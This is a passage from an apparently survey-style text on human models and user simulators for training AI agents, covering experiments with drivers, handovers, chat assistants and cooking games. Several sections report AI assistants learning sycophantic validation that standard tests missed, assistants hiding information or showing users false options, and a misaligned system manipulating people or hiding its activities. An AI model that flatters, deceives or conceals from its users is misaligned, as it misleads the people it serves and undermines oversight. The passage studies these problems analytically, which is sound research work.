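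In a later study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the assistant can't tell users apart. They took an existing set of simulated users for training empathetic assistants, 24.6% of whom privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and varied this share from 0 to 50%. They then tested the trained assistants on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of these posts.

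A simple calculation shows why hidden wishes matter. Suppose that reassuring a user who is at fault raises the rating by 4 if they want validation and lowers it by 1 if they don't. An assistant that recognises the first group will reassure only them, however few they are. If it can't, and a share v of users want validation, reassuring everyone changes the average rating by

4v − (1 − v) = 5v − 1

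This is positive once v exceeds 20%, and then users who wanted an honest answer get reassurance too.

The experiment fitted this account, though the change was gradual. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and stayed about the same when there were none. Asking the assistant to be honest didn't measurably reduce the rise, which was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked and 13 for those who didn't. The assistant still distinguished between posters who were and weren't at fault as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either group.

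When the users' goals were visible in training, the assistant mostly targeted its validation at particular users, as in Williams and colleagues' study. In that setting, it endorsed at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) mostly missed the change in both studies, so a developer who relied on them could release such an assistant without noticing.

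Neither study trained on ratings from real users, and simulated users may react differently. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with real and simulated users. Flattery by the user and by the model reinforced each other in the human conversations, but in the simulated ones the model became less flattering after the user became more flattering. A developer who tests with such a simulator could miss this feedback loop.

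There are signs of the problem outside simulation, however. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw overly flattering updates. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites a study in which three weeks of interaction with sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions.

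### Is it safer not to model people?

If an agent can use a human model to influence people, a more detailed model could make the agent more dangerous. For this reason, *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for more research on advanced AI that works without human models. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad abilities at or above human level, and it counts any model of what people approve of as a human model.

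Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that people lose the ability to check the system's work independently. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and experts review the result. Suppose also that 10% of the designs it considers are good, and that all of these look good to the experts. If the system knows nothing about the experts, perhaps 5% of bad designs also look good, and a design that passes review has a 69% chance of being good. If the system has learned what experts approve of and half of the bad designs look good, the chance falls to 18%. They compare such a system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

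They also worry about mistakes in building the system, such as accidentally reversing the sign of its objective so that it minimises what it should maximise. This would be worse if the objective described human preferences than if it described puzzles. A system that has gone wrong could use its knowledge of people to manipulate them or hide its activities. Other parties could threaten what people value to extort a system that cares about it. And a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

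Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive, and they give several reasons why human models are hard to avoid. A useful task is hard to specify completely without referring to what people want, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. They conclude that developers who model people at all should do it very well.

Dragan (2023) argues in *Optimized Misalignment* for better human models, since a wrong one can badly mislead an agent about what people want. The recommender experiment adds another reason, because the fitted user model let the developers predict a harmful shift before deployment. Developers who refuse to model users' reactions can't make that check, and their recommender will still influence users.

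The two sides are partly discussing different uses of human models. A developer can keep a model for testing and leave it out of the agent, although an agent trained against the model will still learn some of what it contains. Avoiding human models altogether has also become less realistic since 2019, when Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text. Today's chat assistants are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they contain a great deal of information about people before anyone fits a user simulator.

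One compromise is to model less about the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to give the person's actions more influence over what happens, without working out what the person wants.

### Would an agent that shares the person's goal still deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games, the framework behind their *Minecraft* assistant, remove the incentive to deceive. An assistant rewarded for a person's approval can increase its reward by fooling them. In an assistance game, the reward depends instead on the person's actual goal, written θ. In the booking example, a false claim of success may win approval, but it earns no reward in an assistance game because the user still has no ticket. Admitting the error is better because the user can then book elsewhere.

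This removes one important motive, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant is always open with people. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, proved that an assistant that shares the person's goal can sometimes do best by hiding information. Suppose a user is choosing which version of a program to install, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's computer. If it can't tell the user which ones these are, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

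That seems helpful, but another of their examples is less comfortable. The assistant is trying to learn whether a user prefers computers built for graphics processing or ordinary ones. Only ordinary ones are available, so it disguises one as a graphics machine and observes which the user picks. This lets it make better choices for the user later, but it has shown the user something false.

Both problems disappear in theory if the person and the assistant can communicate freely. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes effort and can fail.

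The assistant may also withhold information because of how the human model describes mistakes. In a third example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, the user values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the expected rewards are

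summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

manual: ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) + ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) ≈ 3.86

The assistant shows the summary instead of the manual because the modelled user picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the difference is known to be only 1, but less than 2% of the time when it appears to be 4. If real users would choose whichever setting the manual listed as better, hiding the manual would gain them nothing, and the assistant's only reason to withhold it would be an error in the human model.

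The human model must also include the consequences of deception. In their formal description of the game, Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that the person's actions depend only on the current situation and the goal. Such a person can't become suspicious after catching the assistant in a lie, or stop checking its work after a run of successes. An agent trained with them has no reason to protect their trust, unless that trust is included in the description of the situation.

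The incentive argument also depends on a reliable source for θ. In the *Minecraft* game, the developers chose the blueprint and could compute the true reward during training. Once deployed, the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour. If the human model is wrong about how goals lead to behaviour, the assistant may work against the person without any motive to deceive.

Finally, θ is fixed in these games, so the assistant can't gain anything by changing what the person wants. Real preferences change, partly in response to the agent. If the developers make the human model more realistic by letting θ change, and reward the agent for satisfying whatever the person wants at the time, the news app again gets more reward by giving its user a taste for gossip.

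## Testing a human model: resemblance or usefulness

A developer with several candidate human models has to choose one to train the agent with. The usual way is to measure how closely each model's behaviour resembles recordings of people, using prediction loss, statistics on style or speed, or judges who try to tell the two apart. The alternative is to measure each model's usefulness by training an agent with it and testing how well that agent performs with people.

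Resemblance takes much less work to measure, because it requires only the model and some held-out recordings. Measuring downstream utility requires training an agent against each candidate model and then testing every agent. Measuring resemblance would be enough if it always ranked the models in the same order as downstream utility.

### Why the two standards can disagree

Researchers met this problem earlier in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses those predictions to plan. Developers train the model to predict the next step, but they want high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found that better predictions did not always go with better performance, and named the problem objective mismatch. A model can be useful for a task without being accurate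 everywhere, and can fail despite being accurate overall if its errors fall in the few situations that decide the task.

Which errors matter also depends on the agent. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey proposed solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

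The clarifying question from earlier shows how this happens with a human model. With the same rewards, asking is worthwhile when more than 60% of users would answer. Suppose 65% would, and model A predicts 58% while model B predicts 95%. Model A is much closer to the truth and has the lower cross-entropy loss, 0.66 against 1.08. But its prediction falls below the 60% threshold, so an assistant trained with model A replies at once and earns a reward of 6, while one trained with model B asks and earns 6.5 on average.

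The agent also practices with the human model, which is a second reason why the model that most resembles a person may not be the most useful. In the cooking game, a competent clone made soup by itself, so an unskilled agent paired with it from the start learned little. Even a perfect copy of a person could have this drawback. The best training partner may be one that forces the agent to deal with difficulties early.

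### Fourteen models of drivers and people handing over objects

Jiang and colleagues tested whether measures of resemblance could identify the most useful human model in two robotics tasks. For the first task, motorway driving, they fitted eight driver models to 40 drone recordings of German motorways and a separate set of eight to the remaining 20. They trained robot cars with the first set of models and tested the cars with the second.

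Three of the models, Gipps, Krauß and IDM, follow standard traffic formulas with a few numbers fitted to the recordings. Three are behavioural clones: a plain neural network, a mixture network that can represent several alternative actions, and an attention network that also uses the last few moments of driving. The last two accelerate and steer at random, one with a wider range of steering.

| Drivers | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Average KL divergence from people |
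|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.31 |
| Plain network | 63.13% | 75.36% | 0.03 |
| Mixture network | 49.35% | 41.17% | 0.10 |
| Attention network | 44.60% | 4.99% | 0.15 |
| Random | 90.75% | 52.24% | 0.05 |
| Random, wider steering | 98.17% | 87.16% | 0.06 |

The last column compares how often different speeds, accelerations, distances to the car ahead and relative speeds occur. By this measure, drivers who steer at random look more human than drivers who follow traffic formulas and hardly ever crash. The measure compares each feature separately, so a collision barely affects the result. This form of the KL divergence also penalises a model mainly for missing things that people do, which favours random drivers because they do a little of everything.

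The published divergences also seem too small. Three quarters of the narrower random drivers' speeds were below 28.8 metres per second, but fewer than half of people's were. That difference alone implies a speed divergence of at least 0.14, but the reported value is 0.03. The ranking may still be roughly right if the other values are too small by a similar factor.

In the second task, a robot hand had to reach the hand of a person holding out an object. Jiang and colleagues had 1,281 usable recordings of people handing over a baton. They fitted six models of the giver's hand to six pairs of people, and six test models to another six pairs. Three models generate a path without reacting to the robot. One produces a smooth straight line, another produces part of an ellipse, and the third, a movement-primitive model, reproduces the shapes of recorded movements. The other three are neural networks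 that react to the robot's hand. The robot earned reward for getting closer to the giver's hand and a bonus for coming within 20 centimetres.

#### The measures of resemblance

Besides KL divergence, the researchers tried five measures common in research on generated images and movements:

- **Fréchet distance** compares the averages and spreads of the generated and recorded behaviour.
- **Density** is high when generated examples fall where recorded ones are concentrated.
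- **Coverage** is the share of recorded examples that have a generated one nearby.
- **The pairwise gap** compares how much the examples differ from one another in each set.
- **The nearest-example gap** compares how far generated and recorded examples are from the closest recorded one.

For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Fréchet distance is

distance = (μ_people − μ_model)² + (σ_people − σ_model)²

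People drove at 31.18 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 5.25. The Gipps drivers averaged 28.64 with a standard deviation of 3.90, so their distance from the human drivers on speed alone would be about 8.3. The mixture network's drivers averaged 31.33 with a standard deviation of 5.19. Their distance would be 0.03, even though they crashed about half the time.

A trajectory contains too many numbers to compare directly. The researchers therefore condensed each one with either principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most, or a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct trajectories. Both methods require a developer to choose settings, so the researchers repeated the comparison with several settings.

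#### Choosing a training partner by resemblance

They trained an agent with each human model, using three random starting points, and averaged its reward over all the test models for that task. If a developer chooses the human model with the best resemblance score, the regret is

regret = (best agent's reward − chosen agent's reward) / (best agent's reward − worst agent's reward)

If the agents' rewards range from 14 to 24 and the chosen agent earns 20, the regret is 4/10, or 0.4. Regret runs from 0, when the measure picks the best training partner, to 1, when it picks the worst. The table gives the range of regrets across the settings.

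| Measure | Driving, network | Driving, PCA | Handover, network | Handover, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.00–0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.01–0.61 | 0.01–0.85 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.07 |
| Coverage | 0.00–0.61 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.00–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise gap | 0.01–0.85 | 0.39 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.07 |
| Nearest-example gap | 0.00–0.85 | 0.01–0.85 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.02–0.67 |

No measure was reliable in both tasks and all settings. Density came closest, but in driving it sometimes led to a poor choice. Changing the size of the compression network alone moved the regret for Fréchet distance from 0.00 to 0.85. A developer could not know which setting to trust without training the agents, and training them would make the measure unnecessary.

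Average KL divergence was the measure whose usefulness reversed most clearly between tasks. The model it ranked best was the plain network in driving, with a regret of 0.00, and the movement-primitive model in handover, with a regret of 1.00. The movement-primitive model's movements also looked among the most human to the researchers, but the mixture network was the best handover partner, even though its hand moved more slowly and jerkily than a person's.

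Regret doesn't show how large the differences between agents were, since the worst agent has a regret of 1 even if it earns almost as much as the best. Jiang and colleagues do report that most of the agents differed. They also compare each measure with what they call random selection, but they calculate this as the average regret of all the measures. Picking a human model at random would instead give the average regret of the models, which could be quite different.

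#### Bad drivers as good practice

In driving, the best policy came from practice with cloned drivers that crashed 63% of the time. Policies trained with clones also did fairly well with rule-following drivers, but policies trained with rule-following drivers did badly with clones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that practising with dangerous drivers works like adversarial training, in which deliberately difficult examples make a policy more robust. The random drivers crashed even more often but produced poor policies, so the researchers think that practice partners also need enough structure in their behaviour for the agent to learn from.

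The choice of test drivers partly explains this result. The average reward gave equal weight to eight kinds of driver, five of which were clones or random drivers. On a real motorway, nearly everyone the car met would drive more like the other three. In a test weighted to reflect this, surviving dangerous drivers would count for less.

However, the same pattern appeared in a test with only IDM drivers. The policy trained with IDM earned 26.9, and the policies trained with Gipps, Krauß and all three clones earned more. By definition, no policy can do better with IDM drivers than the best response to them. Either training with IDM failed to find that best response, or small differences between the separately fitted training and test versions of IDM mattered. A training failure seems more likely, because each policy trained for only 40,000 steps, and drivers who almost never crash may provide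 few of the close encounters that a car needs to learn from. Longer training might have removed the difference.

The results show that resemblance is an unreliable guide to how well an agent will work with other models of people. No people drove or handed over objects in these tests, so the results don't establish which training partner would be best for real drivers.

### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

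Suh and colleagues did test their agents with people. They trained several copies of one assistant, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user. The judges, grading rubric and training algorithm stayed the same. All four simulators in the main comparison came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

- The plain role-playing simulator followed a prompt and wrote every message itself.
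- The real-opening simulator followed the same prompt, but each conversation began with a real user's first message.
- The persona simulator also began with a real message, and its prompt included a randomly chosen trait such as impatience.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from about 269,000 WildChat conversations and began with a real message too.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. Each assistant wrote the last reply in each conversation. Three language models not used in training then checked the replies against about 11 requirements, and the assistant that met more of them won.

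| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-playing | 55.4% ± 2.7 | 53.6% |
| Real opening | 59.9% ± 2.7 | 56.6% |
| Persona | 61.3% ± 2.7 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% ± 2.6 | 61.5% |

Each step towards realism helped, and fine-tuning helped most. Compared with plain role-playing, fine-tuning raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. That makes sense, because writing depends more on working out what the user wants, while a maths problem usually has a correct answer whoever asks it.

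#### The test with 283 people

Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn, two of three assistants replied side by side with their names hidden. The participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

The assistant trained with plain role-playing won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no measurable preference between them. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with plain role-playing (53.4% to 61.1%). Participants often called its replies more personal and natural, though some found them too long.

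This is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters to people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned simulator's conversations also began with real messages, while the plain role-playing simulator invented its own, so either the fine-tuning or the real openings could have helped. The WildBench results suggest that both did. The assistant trained with real openings beat the one trained with plain role-playing 55.2% of the time, and lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 60.0% of the time. People didn't test the real-opening or persona versions.

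The gain on WildBench was also largest for writing, so the advantage could be smaller for other tasks. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so they often worked from a conversation the other had helped to shape. The study therefore compares individual replies better than it compares whole conversations.

#### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulator while keeping the assistant's size the same.

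| Size of fine-tuned simulator | Perplexity on real users | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.85 | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| 14 billion | 4.22 | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| 32 billion | 4.01 | 75.0% | 64.8% |

The larger simulators predicted users better and trained better assistants, so resemblance and usefulness go together here, but only loosely. Perplexity fell most between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the assistant's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It fell much less between 14 and 32 billion, where the assistant clearly improved. With only three sizes tested, perplexity looks like a rough guide to usefulness at best.

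Larger role-playing simulators did not help significantly. The persona simulator's assistant met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 57.5% and 59.2% when newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters played the same role. The researchers suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

User studies are slow, so Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. For this test they added a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, most of them with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the average grade out of 100. Each row has a different simulated user, so only grades in the same row are comparable.

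| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

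A developer who tested each assistant only with its own simulator would think they were all excellent. Plain role-playing raised the grade from 68.5 to 88.5, almost exactly as much as fine-tuning did with the same simulated user. But in the bottom rows, the assistant trained with plain role-playing falls about 10 points behind. The gap to the real-opening assistant also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, perhaps because later messages depend more on how the simulated user reacts.

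The cross-simulator test correctly identified the better of the two trained assistants that people later compared, but it was less accurate about the size of the improvement. Even when tested with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with plain role-playing appeared to gain 12 points, whereas people noticed no improvement. One possible reason is that the table uses the same kind of reward as training did, so an assistant that had learned to score well with the judges would keep that advantage whoever played the user. WildBench used different judges and showed a smaller gain. To check whether an assistant has overfit to the simulated user or to the judges, a developer has to change both.

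#### MIMESIS and nine unfamiliar users

Phan and colleagues used cross-simulator testing for their simulator, MIMESIS. They trained it on human conversations, users' own reports of their thoughts, and 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as changing the requirements midway or failing to answer a clarifying question properly. They used the same algorithm to train two agents, one with the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS simulating the user and the other with GPT-5.5 simulating the user.

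The test covered eight environments, three of them new to the agents, and nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered. Five of the users were general models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were purpose-built simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the agent trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine users, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. Its lead ranged from 1.46 to 4.55 points.

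In a further version, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training gave more weight to the words in the reply that the note made more likely. This raised the average to 31.09, and results again improved for every simulated user. The finished agent doesn't see any notes.

MIMESIS also did well on resemblance, scoring 94.0 on one measure of how closely simulated conversations follow real ones, against 80.6 for the best competitor, Claude Opus 5. The more lifelike simulator was also more useful, but only two simulators were compared as training partners, and they differ in many ways. Training another agent with Claude Opus 5 would have been informative, since that model came between MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 on a broader index of simulation ability.

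No people tested these agents. The nine simulated users were also not fully independent checks, because OSim-8B had trained on the same collection of simulation tasks as MIMESIS, and the general models probably share many behaviours typical of assistants.

Phan and colleagues also measured how difficult the customer-service tasks described earlier were with simulated customers. They report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and 82.4–84.4% of the time when any of three leading general models played the customer. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people. However, Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% for an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from that study, part of the gap could be due to a better agent rather than easier customers.

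### Can a less lifelike simulator be more useful?

The success of fine-tuned simulators seems to conflict with the 451-person comparison, where UserLM-8B and three other specialised models scored lower for realism than many general models. Suh and colleagues built their simulator in much the same way as UserLM-8B, so it's unclear why it was the better training partner.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. In the 451-person comparison, the simulators had to follow detailed instructions about flights and orders. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models had trouble with these instructions, and that this is why the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. The same trouble could have lowered the models' realism scores. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulator received only a short statement of the user's goal, and its conversations resembled those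 it had learned from. They expect it would struggle with the customer-service tasks, where the instructions can run to thousands of tokens.

Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. OSim-8B, trained on a much wider range of human behaviour, scored almost as well as the best general model in the customer-service comparison, and Phan and colleagues report an even higher score for MIMESIS.

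Objective mismatch could also contribute. Some of the realism index's six components probably matter little for training. A simulated customer who includes too many order numbers loses points, but may still teach the agent to cope with short replies and sudden objections. UserLM-8B scored lower overall than GPT-4o, but its reactions to errors were closer to people's.

No direct evidence supports this last explanation. Zhou and colleagues didn't train agents with the simulators they scored, and Suh and colleagues didn't calculate the index for the simulators they trained with. An experiment could show which components of realism matter by calculating the index for several simulators, training agents with each one, and then testing those agents with people.

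### What each test can show

The available tests differ mainly in who or what plays the person. The table lists them from weakest to strongest evidence that an agent will work with people.

| Test partner | What a good result shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator used in training | Training raised the reward | Any gain that depends on that simulator's errors |
| A different simulator | The gain doesn't depend on one simulator | Errors that the simulators share |
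| A proxy human | The gain carries over to a model of people whose data played no part in training | Gaps in the recordings, and people's ability to adapt |
| Real people | The agent works for these people on these tasks | Other people, other tasks and long-term use |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because a carefully chosen set of different simulators can be a harder test than a weak proxy human. The simulator fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations belongs in both categories because it differed from every simulator used in training and was fitted to separate human data.

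A proxy human can share the clone's errors if both learned from the same kind of data. In the cooking experiment, both models learned from people playing with each other, so neither had data on how people treat an AI partner. If an agent exploits an error that both models make, its score with the proxy will be too high.

It also matters how similar the test model is to the one used in training. Jiang and colleagues tested their agents with newly fitted models of the same kinds used in training, and the cross-tests in *Minecraft* had a similar limitation. A developer can make a proxy more independent by fitting a different kind of model, or by using data from another period or group of people. Splitting data by person also helps. Suh and colleagues kept all the conversations from each scrambled internet address in either the training data or the test data, so that a simulator would seldom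 be tested on someone it had learned from.

Testing with a proxy can also underestimate an agent. People learned to work around the self-play cook's habits, which a clone without memory can't do. An agent with odd but consistent habits may therefore do better with people than with a proxy.

Tests with real people avoid these problems, but they are expensive, which limits how much a developer can compare. Suh and colleagues needed 283 participants to compare three assistants to within about four percentage points. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many participants, or more than 1,100. That study could still miss a one-point difference, and a developer may have dozens of simulators and settings to compare.

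Developers will therefore keep using cheaper tests to decide which agents to show to people. Of the three assistants that people compared, WildBench and the cross-simulator test both correctly ranked the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator first. They also ranked the assistant trained with plain role-playing above the untrained one, though people didn't notice a difference between those two.

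## Changing the pipeline: repeated collection, no human data, no explicit model

So far developers have gone through the three stages once and in order. They can also repeat the stages, leave out the human data, or leave out the human model.

### Repeating the cycle

An obvious remedy for distribution shift is to let people use the new agent, record what they do, refit the model to the old and new recordings together, and retrain the agent.

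The earlier model of drivers was wrong in 40% of close merges. Suppose the first 10,000 recorded situations include 200 close merges, and the new robot car spends 30% of its time in them. The next 10,000 situations then add 3,000 close merges, so the refitted model has sixteen times as many examples of the situation the old model predicted worst. But the car was still using the old model during those 3,000 merges, so it mispredicted the other driver about 1,200 times.

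The best-known algorithm of this kind is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues developed for imitating an expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning with an interactive data-collection loop:

1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
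3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new clone.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the clone that performs best in validation.

This counters distribution shift because the expert's answers cover the situations that follow the clone's own mistakes. For a task of length T, Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's clones has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Without DAgger, the extra cost can grow with the square of T. As before, u is the most that a single mistake can add, but ε is now the lowest average error that any one clone could achieve over all the rounds. If the network is too simple to copy the expert in all these situations, ε stays large and the guarantee is weak.

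One test of DAgger used a racing game, where a person showed how to steer on a track with no barriers. More laps by the expert didn't improve an ordinary clone, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles, much like the cloned cooks, because its expert had always jumped well before reaching them.

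Applying this to a human model is partly easier, because people who use the agent show how they respond without being asked. But the human model's errors can still compound in rollouts. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an extension, Data as Demonstrator, that uses data aggregation to reduce this compounding.

DAgger's expert shows the learner what it should have done, whereas the agent's partner only reacts to what the agent did. Repeated collection can therefore leave the agent stuck if it never tries the better action, as happened to the robot car that didn't merge. The proof also assumes that the expert's answers stay the same. If people have changed their habits since the first round, the oldest recordings only show how they treated an earlier version of the agent.

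The best evidence with real people is still DeepMind's tower-building experiment, although the team there refitted a reward model instead of a human model.

### What early failures cost

The game put the kart back whenever it fell off the track, but a driver cut off by an early version of a self-driving car has no such protection, and a customer may not give a bad assistant a second chance. Customers who leave also drop out of the next dataset, so the refitted model describes the more patient ones who stay.

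Ross and colleagues let the expert take control part of the time. For example, if the expert chooses each action in round i with probability βᵢ = 0.5^(i−1), it chooses every action in the first round, about half in the second and a quarter in the third. In *Super Mario Bros.* this schedule raised the average distance travelled only from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long. With people, the main benefit of expert control would be safety, but it takes more of the expert's time, and the data then cover fewer of the situations the agent reaches by itself.

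### Fictitious Co-Play: many artificial partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) avoids both recordings and risky early trials. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 cooking agents separately by self-play, each with different random starting settings. It saves three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained (earning about half the final reward) and fully trained. It then freezes all 96 and trains a new agent as the best response to the group, pairing it with a randomly chosen partner in each game.

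The different starting settings lead to different habits, such as which way to walk around a counter, and the three versions differ in skill. The new agent has a memory, so it can adjust once it sees how its partner plays.

The less-trained versions were essential. With a proxy human, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with just the finished partners. With partners that acted at random, the figure fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Finished partners always do their share, so an agent that trains only with them gets no practice at working with someone who doesn't. Real players also spent much of the game standing still, which skilled self-play agents rarely do. Replacing the less-trained versions with partners of varied network design gave only 7.0 soups with the proxy. Increasing the number of separately trained partners from 4 to 32 raised the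 score from 8.4 soups to 10.6, but going to 128 raised it only to 10.8.

In the user study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. They delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a clone of human players (p < .001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = .047).

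The clone had very little to learn from, so this result may not show that human data are unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of the data, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many recordings per kitchen. The study shows that many artificial partners can be better than one clone fitted to a few games.

The artificial partners are also all trained to earn points for soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks tomato soup, even though it takes longer. No reward-seeking partner would do this, so the agent has never learned to help with it and spoils the person's soup. Adding more partners of the same kind wouldn't solve this.

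Training partners that start from different settings can still develop the same habits. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* varies the partners by penalising them for entering certain states, which forces them to find another way to do the task. In a game where four players must reach four different destinations, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but 236 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957.

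### GAMMA: generating new partners

Even a large group of partners leaves gaps in the behaviour it covers. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model that can produce new partners. The method is called GAMMA, short for Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation.

GAMMA describes a player's style with a hidden variable z, a list of 16 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean, but they may come to reflect skill, speed or a preferred route. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game and estimates z. Another, the decoder, takes z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

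average of Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) − β · KL(q(z | game), standard normal)

Here q is the encoder's estimate of z, p is the decoder's prediction, and β sets the strength of the second term. The first term is the behaviour-cloning objective with z as an extra input, which lets the model avoid averaging a player who walks clockwise with one who walks anticlockwise. The second term keeps the values of z for recorded games close to a standard normal distribution. Without it, the encoder could spread these values so widely that a randomly drawn z wouldn't correspond to any sensible player.

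To train the agent, the developers draw a new z for each game, keep it fixed throughout, and use the decoder as the partner. Some draws fall between the z values of the recorded players, so the agent also trains with partners whose styles none of those players had.

The recorded games can come from people, artificial partners or both. For the combined version, GAMMA-HA ("human-adaptive"), the researchers trained the model on 100,000 games between artificial partners and then fine-tuned it on the much smaller set of human games. They encoded the human games, averaged the values of z, and drew new partners from a normal distribution centred on that average. Suppose z were a single number and its average over the human games were 1.5. Partners with z above 1 would then make up 69% of practice games instead of 16%, but the agent would still meet some unusual partners.

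Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new version of that kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. They produced artificial partners using Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi. MEP rewards a group of partners for behaving unpredictably as a whole, and CoMeDi trains partners whose habits don't fit together. The table gives the average scores with people.

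| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Two-ingredient kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play group | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, from that group's games | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi group | 56.9 | 27.1 |
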